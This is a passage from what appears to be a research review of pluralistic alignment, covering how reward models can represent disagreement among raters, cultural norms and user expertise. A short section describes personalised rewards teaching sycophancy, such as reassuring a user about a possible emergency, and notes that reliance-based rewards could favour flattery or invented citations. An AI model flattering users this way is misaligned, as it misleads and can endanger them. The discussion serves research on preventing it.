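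Pluralistic alignment helps less here. An Overton-pluralistic answer that lists several possible capitals for a country would be useless. A distributionally pluralistic model would hedge as often as Japanese speakers do, but that wouldn't make its hedges a clearer warning. A model steered towards a Japanese style could have the same problem.

Still, AISI's approach would fail too if the developer ignored how Japanese readers understand a hedge. They might not recognize a word-for-word translation of an English warning as a warning. A better answer might keep the customary polite phrasing and state the doubt separately, for example by saying that the chatbot could not confirm the fact and naming a place to check it. Researchers would have to test whether this changes what readers do, since the separate statement might also come to sound routine.

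Suppose a woman in Jakarta asks whether she should turn down a job in Berlin to look after her father. Parts of the question are factual, such as what a carer would cost and whether her visa would let her father join her. If raters get these wrong, the developer should treat their judgments as mistakes. But two well-informed raters may still disagree about how much a daughter owes her father, and calling one of them biased would impose the other's values.

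Two of the three forms of pluralism suit this question. An Overton-pluralistic answer could explain why some people would stay, why others would go, and how some families share care from a distance. A steerable model could reason from her own commitments once she had described them. Distributional pluralism would be a poor way to advise her. If 70 percent of the population thought she should stay, the model would tell 70 in every 100 such women to stay and the rest to go, whatever their circumstances. It suits tasks such as predicting how a population would respond to a survey.

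Raters who judge advice about private decisions also express preferences about someone else's life. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. It proves that no rule for combining preferences can at once handle every possible set of preferences, follow any preference that everyone shares, and give at least two people the final say over some matter of their own. A developer who wants to leave private decisions to users may therefore have to limit how much raters' preferences count, even when all the raters agree.

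### Stereotypes and harmful norms

A common objection to following local norms is that it stereotypes people. A chatbot might infer from "Jakarta" that the woman puts family first, when she may have asked because she wants to go. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that steering a model by broad attributes risks "flattening" the people it is meant to represent. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can respond strongly to a demographic label by exaggerating differences that real members of the group don't report. They also warn against treating country or language as a proxy for culture.

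They reply that developers should use such labels to check whether a model serves some groups badly, and rely on observed judgments to learn what people want, which fits the results from PluriHarms. The simplest source of those judgments is the user, so a chatbot could ask the woman what matters most to her before offering advice. Their argument is persuasive for long conversations about personal matters, but less so for a single short question, where the chatbot has to choose a tone before it knows anything about the user.

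A chatbot that ignored local norms would not be neutral either, because models' usual answers lean secular and individualist, as Zhang and colleagues found. When a religious user receives such an answer, the chatbot has also assigned them values based on very little information. The case for some adaptation is therefore strong, but it doesn't justify guessing a person's values from their name or location.

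The other objection is that local norms can be harmful, and a model that follows them may help entrench them. If many people in a population think a daughter should give up her career but a son should not, a distributionally pluralistic model will often produce that answer. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that such a model will repeat common opinions even when they are harmful, and suggest restricting it to reasonable answers. This would rule out extreme cases, but someone must decide what is reasonable, and people disagree about that too.

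Averages can also hide who supports a norm. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical population with two equal groups, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other favour an option. A model that reversed the two figures would misrepresent both groups and still match the overall average of 50 percent. Similarly, a model could match national opinion on the duties of daughters perfectly while misrepresenting what women think. Comparing the model with men and women separately would reveal the error, if the sample contained enough of each.

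Some harmful norms may have less support than ratings suggest, because raters may choose the answer people are supposed to like. Developers could ask raters both which advice they would want for themselves and which they think most people around them would approve of. If most raters privately wanted the woman to feel free to take the job but expected their neighbours to disapprove, training on answers to the second question would reinforce a norm few of them hold.

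## Ways to represent differences between raters

A developer who wants to preserve differences between raters needs a reward model that can represent more than one view of the same answer. Researchers have proposed several designs that differ in what they require from raters during training and from users afterwards.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I've had a headache for three days. Should I see a doctor?" A reassuring answer says it is most likely a tension headache and suggests rest and a painkiller. A cautious answer lists every symptom that could mean something serious and suggests an appointment. A mixed answer reassures briefly, then names two warning signs that would be reasons to see a doctor. All three are accurate, so people can reasonably differ over which is best.

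### Separate rewards for groups

The simplest design sorts raters into groups and fits a reward model to each. Suppose 80 percent of raters mostly want reassurance and 20 percent mostly want to hear the risks, and the two reward models give these scores:

| Answer | Reassurance group (80%) | Risk group (20%) | Weighted sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
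| Cautious | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mixed | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

A weighted sum multiplies each group's reward by its share of raters, and here it favours the reassuring answer. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead train the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. The quantity to maximise is

lowest group's average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

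where β sets the strength of the penalty. This favours the mixed answer. The average covers all prompts, so a group could still do badly on headaches if it did well elsewhere. *MPO* (2025) describes max-min as a generalisation of the weighted sum. A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest number, so max-min amounts to a weighted sum with the least favourable weights.

The developer needs to know which choices came from the same rater, but not which group the rater belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues start with two reward models, assign each rater to the one that better predicts their choices, refit both models, and repeat. In a test with 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, this method sorted all the raters correctly after four rounds.

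When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a pooled reward model predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices and 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. A chatbot trained on pooled rewards from these groups beat the starting model in 55 percent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. The max-min chatbot won 57.5 percent by the majority's standards and 60 percent by the minority's. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, and the test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

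A weakness of max-min is that its choice depends on where zero falls on each group's reward scale. Comparisons fix only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of the risk group's rewards would fit its choices equally well. But the risk group would then never have the lower reward, and max-min would pick the reassuring answer. The weighted sum would still pick the same answer as before, because every answer's total would rise by the same amount. A developer using max-min has to set a zero point for each group, such as its average reward for the starting model's answers, and this choice can decide which group counts as worst off.

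Max-min also does not account for the size of groups. If 1 percent of raters wrongly believed that all painkillers were dangerous, their reward could determine the advice everyone gets.

Demographic groups may also be too coarse. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that people with the same demographic profile can differ in education, media use and circumstances. To predict national survey results, they had a language model write several viewpoints for each group instead of one. Giving all groups equal weight predicted the results slightly better than weighting them by population. This was partly because the model made larger errors for larger groups, so it is not evidence that equal weights are fairer.

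### A hidden description of each rater

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid fixed groups. They give the reward model a third input, z, a list of numbers that describes the rater:

r(x, y, z)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. A second model, the encoder, estimates z from several of the rater's choices. Training adjusts both models to maximise

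log-probability of the rater's choices, given z − β × (distance of the estimated z from a default distribution)

The first term rewards descriptions that help predict choices, and the second limits how much the encoder infers from a few choices. Suppose the person with the headache has previously preferred answers that spelled out the risks of a mortgage and a hiking route. The encoder would give them a z similar to those of other raters who chose such answers, and the reward model would then favour the cautious answer. Nobody has to define in advance a category of raters who want to hear the risks.

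Training requires several choices from each rater, but no personal details. In one test, Poddar and colleagues simulated two kinds of rater, one choosing the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. Their method predicted 76 percent of choices, compared with 47 percent for a pooled reward. They had removed the pairs on which both kinds of rater agreed, so the pooled reward could hardly have done better than chance. The gap would be smaller in ordinary data, where people agree about many answers.

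Rewards for different values of z can end up on very different scales. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues got better results by replacing each raw reward with the average probability that this rater would prefer the outcome to the alternatives. This amounts to a separate Borda count for each rater, which puts everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1 but discards information about how much they care.

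The typical failure of this design is that the reward model learns to ignore z. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) calls this posterior collapse, a term from earlier work on similar models. The reward model can already predict a lot about whether people will like an answer from its text, while a z estimated from a few noisy choices may add little. If the model stops using z, it scores answers the same way for everyone again, even though the system still appears to be personalised.

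Kim and Kim tested for collapse by reversing all of a rater's choices to create an imaginary rater with opposite preferences. The average estimate of z changed sign in a working system but stayed the same in a collapsed one. On a simple dataset about pets, a language model with 3 billion parameters passed this test and one with 8 billion failed, so using a larger model does not prevent collapse. They also saw collapse on the kind of data that Poddar and colleagues had used successfully, which suggests that the method is sensitive to details of the setup.

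The paper's remedy is to train the encoder to give opposite raters opposite descriptions, and it reports less collapse and better predictions. But real raters who disagree rarely do so about everything. Someone who dislikes cautious medical answers still wants the drug names to be right, but the imaginary opposite of a careful rater prefers answers with mistakes.

### Shared reward functions with personal weights

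Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler description of each person. The developer learns a small set of reward functions that everyone shares, V, and gives each rater i a set of weights, w:

r_i(x, y) = w_i · V(x, y) = w_i1 × V_1(x, y) + … + w_iK × V_K(x, y)

The headache table can illustrate this if we treat its two groups' rewards as two shared functions. A person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores the reassuring, cautious and mixed answers 2.4, 0.6 and 1.9, and so prefers the reassuring one. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the scores are 0.6, 2.4 and 1.6, and the cautious answer wins. With equal weights, they are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.75, and the mixed answer wins. Two functions can therefore represent people with a range of preferences. The functions a developer learns from real data have no names and may not match anything as clear as reassurance.

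Learning the shared functions takes data from many people, but a few choices are enough to set the weights for each new person. Bose and colleagues tested this on PRISM, which links ratings to individual participants. They learned the functions from 643 participants, then fitted weights for another 643 using about four comparisons per person. The method predicted 71 percent of the new participants' other choices, compared with 61 percent for a pooled reward and 58 percent for the hidden-description method.

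A gain of ten points from four comparisons is surprisingly large. Chen, Zheng and Zhu, who also used PRISM, found that information about individuals improved accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The two studies used different models and baselines, and a weak pooled reward would make personalisation look better than it is. Researchers could test for this by giving every participant the same average weights in LoRe and measuring how much accuracy falls. In another test by Bose and colleagues, on summaries of Reddit posts, the gain for new raters was 6 points when the method learned from 100 comparisons per rater but about 2 points with 150, because the pooled reward had improved with more data.

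This design can't represent a preference that is missing from the shared functions. If none of the original raters cared whether a hedge was polite, a new rater who does care will get the closest available mixture of other preferences. LoRe also requires weights to be zero or positive, so it can't represent a rater who penalises a quality that other raters reward.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) allows negative weights and adds a vote. The chatbot writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values change, the developer recruits new raters, fits their weights on the existing functions without retraining them, and adds the new raters' reward models to the jury.

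The voting rule can matter as much as the rewards. Suppose 14 of 30 jurors rank the reassuring answer first, 11 the cautious one and 5 the mixed one, and the other 25 all rank the mixed answer second. Instant-runoff voting, Freedman's main rule, eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, so it drops the mixed answer first. Yet head to head, the mixed answer would beat the reassuring one by 16 votes to 14 and the cautious one by 19 to 11. Freedman chose instant runoff because it keeps near-identical answers from splitting the vote.

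Freedman tested the system on simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values she specified by hand on six moral dimensions. Juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under all four voting rules, but a jury that mixed the centuries did so on only one question out of three. This demonstration provides little evidence about real raters, whose values would not already be labelled on those dimensions.

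Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can drift from the population:

error ≤ error in jurors' weights + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ / 2

Here ω is the number of recruitment rounds the jury covers, and δ is the most that values can shift between rounds. A jury drawn from five rounds can be out of date by up to 2δ. But the proof describes people only by the fixed functions, so this error doesn't include any new value those functions can't express.

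### Rewards that predict a spread of judgments

A reward model can also record how much people disagree without recording who holds which view. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each answer an average reward r and a spread s, as if people's judgments followed a bell curve. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is then

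P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

Comparisons alone can't determine the averages and spreads. Suppose 76 percent of raters prefer the cautious answer to the reassuring one. The averages could differ by 1, with a spread of 1 for each answer, or by 2, with a spread of 2 for each, and Φ would give 76 percent in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every average and every spread by the same number, or adding a constant to every average, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. More comparisons would not help, so a developer who reads s as the amount of disagreement may be reading an arbitrary number.

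They prove that two extra questions about each answer are enough to solve the problem. Each question asks whether the answer clears a fixed bar. For example, raters could say whether each headache answer is acceptable and whether it is good. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on the bell curve that match the shares saying yes, then

s = 1 / (z₁ − z₂) and r = s × z₁

| Answer | Acceptable | Good | Average r | Spread s |
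|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 69% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Cautious | 98% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

In a direct comparison, raters would split evenly between these two answers, and a pooled reward would score them equally. The extra questions show that nearly everyone can accept the cautious answer, while almost a third reject the reassuring one. A developer who wants to avoid upsetting people could score each answer at the tenth percentile instead of the average, which gives 0.4 for the cautious answer and −1.6 for the reassuring one.

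On one dataset, adding the two questions raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73 percent to between 78 and 82 percent, while predicting a spread without them worked about as well as using an ordinary reward. However, other AI models answered the extra questions, so the reward model may have improved because it learned from a better judge. A single AI judge also couldn't show how much people disagree. The Malaysian study that asked people whether each answer was acceptable collected data closer to what is needed, but it would also have to ask whether each answer met a second, higher standard and have many more people rate each one.

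Even with good data, a chatbot can't learn from a spread what a particular user wants, as Poddar and colleagues point out. A bell curve is also a poor description of raters who split into two opposed camps. If half the raters value an answer at +3 and half at −1, the model's average is 1, which matches no rater's view. Choosing answers by a low percentile also favours the ones that divide people least, much as the Borda count does.

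### Adding expertise and situation

People want different things from the same chatbot at different times. A nurse might want drug interactions when asking about a patient's headache and simple instructions when asking about her tax return. A developer can represent this by adding inputs for expertise, e, and situation, c:

r(x, y, z, e, c)

In the design with shared functions, the weights could depend on e and c instead. Either way, the training data would have to record what the rater knew about the subject and what setting they had in mind, which ordinary comparison data does not include.

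In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tried to infer expertise separately for each question. They asked 40 students to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot, and recorded 1,270 questions, each with the student's own rating of their expertise from 1 to 5. They also recorded how long students held each key, how long they paused between keys, and their corrections. Students tended to type technical terms faster and more evenly when they knew the subject better.

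GPT-4.1 then estimated expertise from the wording and the typing, after seeing ten of the same student's earlier questions and self-ratings. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.40 points. The average error was slightly higher with wording alone (0.49) and highest with typing alone (0.79). The estimates were worse when the examples came from other students, as they would for a new user.

In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated answers to 522 of their questions on a five-point scale. Answers that ignored expertise averaged 3.59, answers adapted to the estimated level averaged 3.98, and answers adapted to the student's self-rated level averaged 4.01. The last two did not differ significantly, although 16 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Most developers may want to ask users how much they know about the subject, since that worked at least as well as estimating it and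 needed no record of their typing.

Park and colleagues put the expertise level in the chatbot's instructions rather than training a reward model on it. They also measured satisfaction, so their results don't show whether people understood the answers better or relied on them more wisely. For the headache question, expertise should change the vocabulary and the amount of explanation, but everyone needs to be told the same warning signs. Inferring expertise from a question's wording could fail badly here, because a worried patient might copy "bilateral, non-pulsating pain" from a website and receive an answer meant for a neurologist.

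### Knowing who is asking

The designs also differ in what the chatbot has to learn about a user before it can answer:

| Design | Data from raters | Information from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Group rewards combined into one | Enough choices to sort raters into groups | None |
| Hidden description | Several choices from each rater | A few choices |
| Shared functions | A few choices from each of many raters | A few choices, or none if a jury decides |
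| Spread of judgments | Several raters per comparison, and ratings of single answers | None |

Poddar and colleagues assume that a new user will answer between two and eight questions from a fixed list. Some users may not want to compare eight pairs of answers before getting help. Choosing the most informative questions would help, and in a simulated robot task it halved the number needed. If the user answers none, the chatbot must use some average of all raters. When Poddar and colleagues replaced the user's answers with noise, their method did no better than a pooled reward, so a personalised system may be no better than a pooled one for a first-time user who skips the questions.

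The chatbot could instead guess which group a user belongs to, but a wrong guess would give the user a worse answer. In the headache example, suppose the chatbot thinks a user belongs to the reassurance group, with probability g of being right. The reassuring answer is then worth 3g on average, and the mixed answer 2g + 1.5(1 − g), so guessing is better only if g is above 60 percent. Even with a 25-point gap between two demographic groups, the guess would be right only 62.5 percent of the time. On these numbers, tailoring the answer to a user's demographic group would barely be worthwhile, even before counting the offence it might cause.

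A small sample of a person's choices can misrepresent their preferences. If someone picks the more cautious answer 80 percent of the time, there is an 18 percent chance that they pick it no more than twice in four comparisons, which would suggest no preference or the wrong one. With ten comparisons, the chance of a tie or worse falls to about 3 percent. People also share accounts, and one person's preferences may vary by topic. A father who likes brief answers about football may want every detail when his daughter has a headache.

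Learning about users also puts their privacy at risk. A record of which medical or religious answers someone preferred can reveal their health or faith, and a hidden description computed from that record may reveal the same things in a form the user can't read or correct. Typing patterns can help identify people, and Park and colleagues suggest processing this data on the user's own device. They also warn that their method could be biased against people with motor impairments, whose slower typing might look like ignorance of the subject.

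A chatbot can satisfy each user without being pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani treat these as separate goals because accurately predicting one person's preferences doesn't show that a system represents the range of views in a population. For example, someone whose chatbot always reassures them about their symptoms may never learn that other people would see a doctor.

### When personal rewards favour sycophancy

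A pooled reward can teach flattery that most raters like, and a personal reward can teach flattery that only one user likes, because no other raters' choices offset it. Suppose a user's past choices give weights of 0.9 for reassurance and 0.1 for risk. The reassuring headache answer scores 2.7, and the mixed one scores 1.95. If the user then mentions a fever and a stiff neck, which can be signs of meningitis, the reassuring answer becomes dangerous. The user may still prefer it, and training the reward only on preferences would not lower its score.

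One remedy is to keep part of the reward the same for everyone:

r_i(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_i · V(x, y)

where g covers accuracy and safety, and the personal weights apply only to matters such as tone and length. If g subtracts 5 from any answer that misses a possible emergency, the reassuring answer falls to −2.3 and loses. The difficulty is deciding what belongs in g. Hedging belongs in both parts, since it can express courtesy and also tell the reader how likely the answer is to be wrong.

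### Training on reliance and weighting raters

Developers could judge a hedge by what readers do after seeing it instead of by whether they like it. The scoring in the game with Marvin suggests a reward for this:

reward = a × (p − k × (1 − p))

Here a is the share of readers who act on the answer, p is the probability that it is right, and k is the harm of acting on a wrong answer divided by the benefit of acting on a right one. Suppose k is 9 and the chatbot's advice is to stay at home. If the advice is 95 percent likely to be right, the bracket is 0.5, and training favours wording that people will act on. If it is only 80 percent likely to be right, the bracket is −1, and training favours wording that leads people to see a doctor.

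With this reward, the developer can account for differences between languages without asking anyone about norms. If 50 percent of English readers and 70 percent of Japanese readers act on a hedged answer, and the bracket is −1, the answer's reward is −0.5 in English and −0.7 in Japanese, so training would push harder for a clearer warning in Japanese. The developer would need to measure *a*, the share of readers who act on the answer, separately for each language, or predict it from a description of the reader.

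The method has two serious weaknesses. First, it needs questions with known answers and people who act on the chatbot's replies, which makes it slower and more expensive than collecting comparisons. Simulated readers would be cheaper but might misread hedges in the same ways as the model simulating them. Second, whenever the bracket is positive, raising reliance by any means increases the reward, including through flattery or an invented citation, so training would need a separate penalty for those.

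Another approach keeps ordinary ratings but weights raters by their record, an option that the UK AI Security Institute has raised. If a question has one right answer and raters make independent mistakes, the best weight for a judgment that has probability q of being right is

weight = ln(q / (1 − q))

A judgment from a rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one from a rater who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.4, so the first outweighs five of the second. The developer should estimate each rater's accuracy, q, from their record on test questions, not from how sure they sound. Two raters who are both right 70 percent of the time then get the same weight, 0.85, even if one hedges more out of politeness.

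Weighting raters by accuracy makes sense for deciding whether a three-day headache needs a doctor, but it would be wrong for deciding how gently to say so. A rater with a poor record on medical facts may still know what a frightened person wants to hear. If such raters are more common in one group, these weights would quietly remove that group's preferences about tone.

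## Training experiments with different groups' ratings

Researchers have tested most of these designs on simulated raters or stored choices. A more direct experiment is to train the same model on different people's ratings and compare the results. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They also varied the rating scale and how they combined conflicting ratings, and these choices changed the models at least as much as the raters' identity did.

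### Ratings from the United States and Germany

Each participant rated five AI answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness on a five-point scale, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and some were openly hostile to women. The answers came from one 2023 model, Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, which has no safety filtering. To get a range of views, the researchers told it to write some answers as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

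About three people rated each answer, and in 85.3 percent of cases they did not all give the same rating. This can happen without deep conflict, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings. Three people who each chose between those two at random would differ 75 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is more informative because it allows for chance. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each gender, political and ethnic group that Ali and colleagues compared, so women, for example, often disagreed with other women.

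Participants' country of residence had no significant effect on any of the five ratings. Germans read the answers in German and Americans read them in English, so the comparison covers language as well as country, though opposite effects of language and country could have cancelled out. Both countries are rich and Western, so the result doesn't rule out larger differences between other countries.

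Ali and colleagues did report differences by other traits. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher than white participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, so the differences in the share of people who agree are smaller. If half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45 percent of the men would. If half of the liberal or white participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 56 percent of the conservatives and 59 percent of the Black participants would. The researchers tested 70 such effects and found seven significant, all at about the 1 percent level, where chance alone would produce about one.

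### Models trained on one group's ratings

The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. Both sides of each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. The researchers repeated the training with seven models, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The table gives the differences between the trained models, in percentage points for emotional awareness and in points out of 100 for toxicity:

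| Training data compared | Difference between the models |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity 3.4 points lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 5.0 points higher |
| White raters instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness 4.7 points higher |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | Toxicity 4.4 points lower |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | Toxicity 8.4 points lower |

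Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. This may be because raters who find most answers emotionally aware give a model less information about which ones aren't. Or GPT-4o-mini's scoring may be closer to the liberal and white participants' view of emotional awareness, in which case a model that had correctly learned another group's norm would score lower.

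The study can't separate these explanations, because the participants did not judge the trained models. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85 percent of the time, but this shows only that their standards were similar to GPT-4o-mini's. The toxicity ratings have the same problem, because GPT-4o-mini's instructions defined toxicity as including rudeness and disrespect, and people's norms differ on what is rude. Ali and colleagues describe the models trained on women's, liberals' and white people's ratings as improvements, which takes GPT-4o-mini's standard for granted.

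The groups were also small. Only 138 participants were Black, so each model in the ethnic comparison learned from at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

### Rating scales and majority votes

Training on all the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained models, while training on binary ratings reduced it by 19.8 points. The five-point scale was therefore about 22 percent more effective, but the difference of 4.4 points is not much larger than the effect of the raters' gender. The researchers created the binary ratings by merging the five-point ratings and discarding the neutral ones. The binary scale may have done worse partly because it had less data, and people asked a yes-or-no question might have answered differently.

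The handling of disagreement made a larger difference:

| Method | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| Pick one rater at random | 14.6 |
| Keep only answers that all raters scored alike | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating was about 53 percent more effective than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that discarding it weakens training. Another explanation is that majority votes work badly with three raters and five options. If the raters choose "strongly disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Taking a majority vote would therefore often be the same as picking one rater at random, and the two methods did perform about equally well.

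The methods also left different amounts of data. Keeping every rating left about three times as many labels as a majority vote, while requiring full agreement left only about 15 percent of the answers. But averaging, which like a majority vote produces one label per answer, did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average keeps some information about how strongly people felt, but it doesn't preserve disagreement, since "neutral" can stand for three neutral raters or for two who strongly disagree with each other. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority votes than for preserving disagreement.

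Each of these methods produced one model for everybody rather than a separate one for the minority. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents minority views any better. None of the seven models in the experiment had safety training, and even training them on emotional awareness alone cut toxicity by about 15 points, so almost any ratings of decent behaviour may improve such a model. Current chatbots produce much less toxic text to begin with, so the effects on them would probably be smaller.

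### A reward model for each country

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each country. Their method, SCPO, is meant to capture what is distinctive about a country's preferences without exaggerating it. They used the choices of PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and Britain, which they treated as representing majority opinion.

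SCPO starts with a "global" reward model trained on general data. Suppose a participant in Mexico preferred answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the global model assigns to this choice. If the probability is above a threshold, such as one half, SCPO discards the pair, because the global model already predicts it. The remaining pairs get a weight:

weight = min(exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β), 1)

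Here r is the global model's reward, and a larger β makes the weights more equal. A South African participant preferred a poem about family that the global model scored 0.28 lower than the alternative. With β at 1, this choice gets a weight of about 0.76. A Canadian participant preferred an answer in which the AI declined to judge whether Nietzsche was wrong. The global model scored this answer 1.40 lower than the alternative, so the choice gets a weight of 0.25.

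SCPO gives less weight to choices that conflict more sharply with the global model, on the assumption that they are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. This is sometimes right. One of the most divergent responses in PRISM was an answer about cheesecake that ended in a string of computer code. But real differences in norms would also produce sharp conflicts. The Canadian's preferred answer began "As an AI language model", a kind of phrase that lowered scores in PRISM as a whole. If people in some country valued such reminders, SCPO would give the least weight to the choices that showed this most clearly.

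With an older global model from OpenAssistant, SCPO predicted 63.4 percent of participants' choices on average, compared with 62.1 percent for ordinary training on the same country's data. The largest gain was in Mexico, where accuracy rose by almost 7 points in one version. Judging from the published percentages, the Mexican test had about 122 pairs of answers, so the gain was about eight pairs. With a newer global model, Tülu 3, the best version of SCPO beat ordinary training by just 0.15 points on average, and the full method did worse.

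Which pairs were discarded did matter with the older model. Average accuracy was 63.7 percent when Oh and colleagues used the global model to choose the pairs to discard, and 60.3 percent when they discarded the same number at random.

Oh and colleagues also looked separately at the choices on which a country's participants disagreed with the global model. The tuned version of SCPO correctly predicted only 29 percent of these, against 27 percent for ordinary training, so the "Mexican" or "Chilean" reward model still agreed with the global one on most of them. Training only on the disputed pairs, without weights, raised the figure to 63 percent, but accuracy on all choices fell to 47 percent, worse than guessing. They intend SCPO as a compromise between these extremes, and warn that the disputed choices don't necessarily reflect authentic cultural values.

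Real people from each country supplied the choices in this test, which is a strength. However, those choices came from earlier conversations in English, even for participants in Chile, Mexico and Israel. Nobody in those countries used a chatbot trained with the new reward models.

### Norms that nobody states

A person's choices reveal their norms only indirectly, so another approach is to start with the norms themselves. Suppose colleagues at a German company give a departing employee a present at her farewell party. She could open it in front of them, or thank everyone warmly and open it at home. According to *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the German norm is to open a present on receiving it. General reward models gave a higher score to the polite-sounding suggestion to wait, but a reward model trained with CRISP gave a higher score to opening the present at the party, although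 the question never mentioned the norm.

CRISP's data begins with about 1,600 norms from existing datasets, covering 19 cultures. GPT-5.5 turned each norm into up to three everyday situations. To check a situation, one copy of GPT-5.5 tried to decide what to do without being given the norm, and another checked whether the decision fitted the norm and whether the situation's text revealed the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol was then given the norm and scored many chatbots' replies from 1 to 5. The CRISP reward model learned from pairs of replies with different scores.

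Yuan and colleagues used this reward model to pick the best of 16 replies to each of 222 new situations. The chosen replies scored 3.92 on average, compared with 3.60 for random picks and 3.83 for picks by the best general reward model, which was more than 17 times as large. Training three chatbots on CRISP's rewards raised their average scores by 0.24 to 0.73 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the scores in both training and testing, so some of these gains may come from learning to match its particular way of scoring. This is less of a concern for results on CultureForest, a separate benchmark with its own scoring method. Picking from 16 replies raised the score there from 56.9 to 60.2 out of 100. Training raised one chatbot's score by 11.9 points and another's by 1.4, but didn't change the third's.

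Yuan and colleagues tried adding a second reward for recognising the relevant norm:

total reward = cultural reward + λ × probability that the reply rests on the norm

A separate model, which is given the norm, estimates the probability, and λ sets how much that probability counts. Including it raised all three chatbots' scores on the new situations a little further. It addresses the problem that a chatbot rewarded for behaviour alone can recommend the right action for the wrong reason and then fail when the situation changes slightly.

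Human evaluation was limited to two annotators, who scored 100 replies and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as they agreed with each other. Like the model, they were given the norm, so their agreement shows that the model applies a written norm much as a person would. It doesn't show that Germans accept the norm, and two people can't represent 19 cultures. CRISP also assumes one norm for each situation, so it doesn't account for Germans who would rather wait until they get home. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and caution against treating the norms as rules for every member of a culture.

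### Writing the criteria before judging

A reward model could also work out the relevant norm for itself. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called Think-as-Locals. The researchers first built CARB, a benchmark covering ten cultures, in which a reward model has to pick the one culturally suitable answer out of four. Guessing would give 25 percent, and the best existing model averaged 76.5 percent. Models generally did worst on questions about values.

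Weaker reward models often based their scores on the wrong features. The researchers took 300 questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and changed either the cultural content of the answers or only their surface, for example by rephrasing them or deleting the name of the culture. The best models' scores changed most when the content changed, while the weaker models' scores changed more when the surface did. A weaker model might therefore score an answer higher for mentioning China even if it described a Chinese custom wrongly.

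With Think-as-Locals, the reward model first writes criteria for a good answer in the relevant culture, then uses them to compare the answers. During training, it gains a point when its choice matches the stored label and loses one when it doesn't. It also gets a bonus if its criteria make the correct choice more probable. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 62.6 to 78.8 percent.

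Most of that gain probably comes from the training data. An existing method that also has the model reason before judging, but without the structured criteria, reached 75.5 percent after comparable training. This suggests that the criteria and the bonus account for only about 3 of the 16 points.

The labels come mainly from AI models, which wrote the suitable answers from accurate cultural references and the unsuitable ones from mismatched references. Annotators checked a sample of 200 sets for each culture. Zhang and colleagues also trained chatbots with 17 different reward models and found that the reward models with higher CARB scores produced chatbots that did better on three other cultural tests. But GPT-4o graded two of those tests, and the third had fixed answers, so none measured how local people reacted.

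### Judging style without errors to spot

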